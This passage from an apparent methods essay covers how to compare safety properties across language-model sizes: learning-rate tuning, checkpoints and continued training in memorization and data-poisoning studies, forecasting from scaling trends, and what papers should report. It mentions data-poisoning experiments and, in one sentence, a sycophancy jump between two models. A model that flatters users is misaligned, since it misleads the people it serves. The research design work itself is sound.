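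Checkpoints have another limitation in memorization and poisoning studies. If a researcher spreads 250 documents evenly over 500 billion tokens, the model has seen only about 50 of them after 100 billion. Comparing that checkpoint with the final model keeps the documents' share of the text constant but changes their number. To measure how additional text dilutes the effect of the same 250 documents, the researcher has to put all 250 into the shorter run, which means training it separately.

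Continued training uses even less computation. Training existing 1B and 8B models on another 50 billion tokens takes about a twelfth as much as the full design, and the researcher can randomize everything in the new text. This gives good evidence on the effect of the inserted data within each model. The comparison between sizes is weaker because any differences in the models' original training remain, and because models retain recent text better than early text.

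### Tuning the learning rate at each size

The learning rate is the hardest setting to hold equal across model sizes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best rate falls as models grow, while the best weight decay rises. The best rate can also depend on the amount of training text. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that, for a model of fixed size, the best rate was proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.32, so it was about 40% lower with five times as much text. *Predictable Scale* (2025) also found that the best rate depends on both model size and the amount of text, although *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that the amount of text had little effect.

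Hubble used the same peak learning rate, 0.0004, for both model sizes and both corpora, and that rate is unlikely to have suited all four combinations equally well.

Tuning the learning rate separately for every model takes a lot of compute. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, tried ten learning rates for each of several model sizes up to 707 million parameters. The usual shortcut is to tune small models and extend the trend along a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the best rates for larger models and longer runs were higher than that line predicted. A better method was to tune the full-size model on shorter runs and extrapolate to the full length, using how much each step changes the direction of the weights instead of the learning rate. With 13% of the compute of a full sweep, this method predicted a rate that needed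 only about 1% more training to match the best one. Extrapolating the learning rate itself from the same runs gave a rate that needed 17% more.

Tuning each model's learning rate for the lowest loss can still leave size and training confounded in a safety comparison. If the larger model ends up with a lower rate, the rate again varies with size, and in *TRAP* that was enough to make the 1B model memorize less than the 70M one. Using one shared rate avoids this but may put one of the sizes at a disadvantage.

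The most informative approach is to train each size at several reasonable learning rates and report the safety result for all of them. If the larger model recites more text at every rate, the learning rate can't explain the difference. Using three rates for just the two 100-billion-token combinations would increase the compute needed for the factorial design by a third.

### Do forecasters need the bundled trend?

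Developers don't train their most capable models under matched conditions. A forecaster could therefore reasonably object that the effect of parameter count alone is irrelevant, and that forecasts should extrapolate the trend that includes everything else that changes with size.

For capability, there is good support for comparing models across families after adjusting for differences between the families. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models without training any. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, but after allowing for that, the performance of stronger models was surprisingly predictable. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of predicting benchmark scores, and a simple regression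 on total compute with a constant for each family did slightly better than the paper's own method. However, that regression doesn't separate parameter count from the amount of training data.

The bundled trend predicts well as long as developers keep changing the same things in the same proportions. In the earlier example with invented slopes, recitation in Gemma 2 rose by only 0.02 for each tenfold increase in size. If the developer ran short of new text and enlarged only the model, the next tenfold increase would add 0.10. A forecaster who knew both slopes could predict that, but one who had only the trend would underestimate the increase by a factor of five.

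Sudden changes in the training recipe also affect safety properties more than benchmark scores. No trend in size or compute would have predicted the 35-point jump in sycophancy between two OpenAI models of the same size.

The objection holds for short-range forecasts when the training recipe is stable. It is much weaker for developers and regulators, who have to decide what to change. If larger models recite more text because they have more parameters, a developer could train a smaller model or dilute the text in the training data. If they recite more because they were trained on some passages more often, removing duplicates would be cheaper, and limiting model size would achieve little.

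### What a paper should report

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details that others would need to replicate them. A paper that claims a safety property changes with size should give at least the following:

- the parameter count of each model, with and without embeddings
- the training tokens for each size, including how much of the text was repeated
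- any distillation, and any post-training that differed between sizes
- the peak learning rate and its schedule at each size, and whether any model is an unfinished checkpoint
- what the comparison holds fixed: tokens, tokens per parameter, compute or loss
- the number of independent training runs per size, with the result of each one
- the slope with its standard error, and how it changes at other reasonable learning rates
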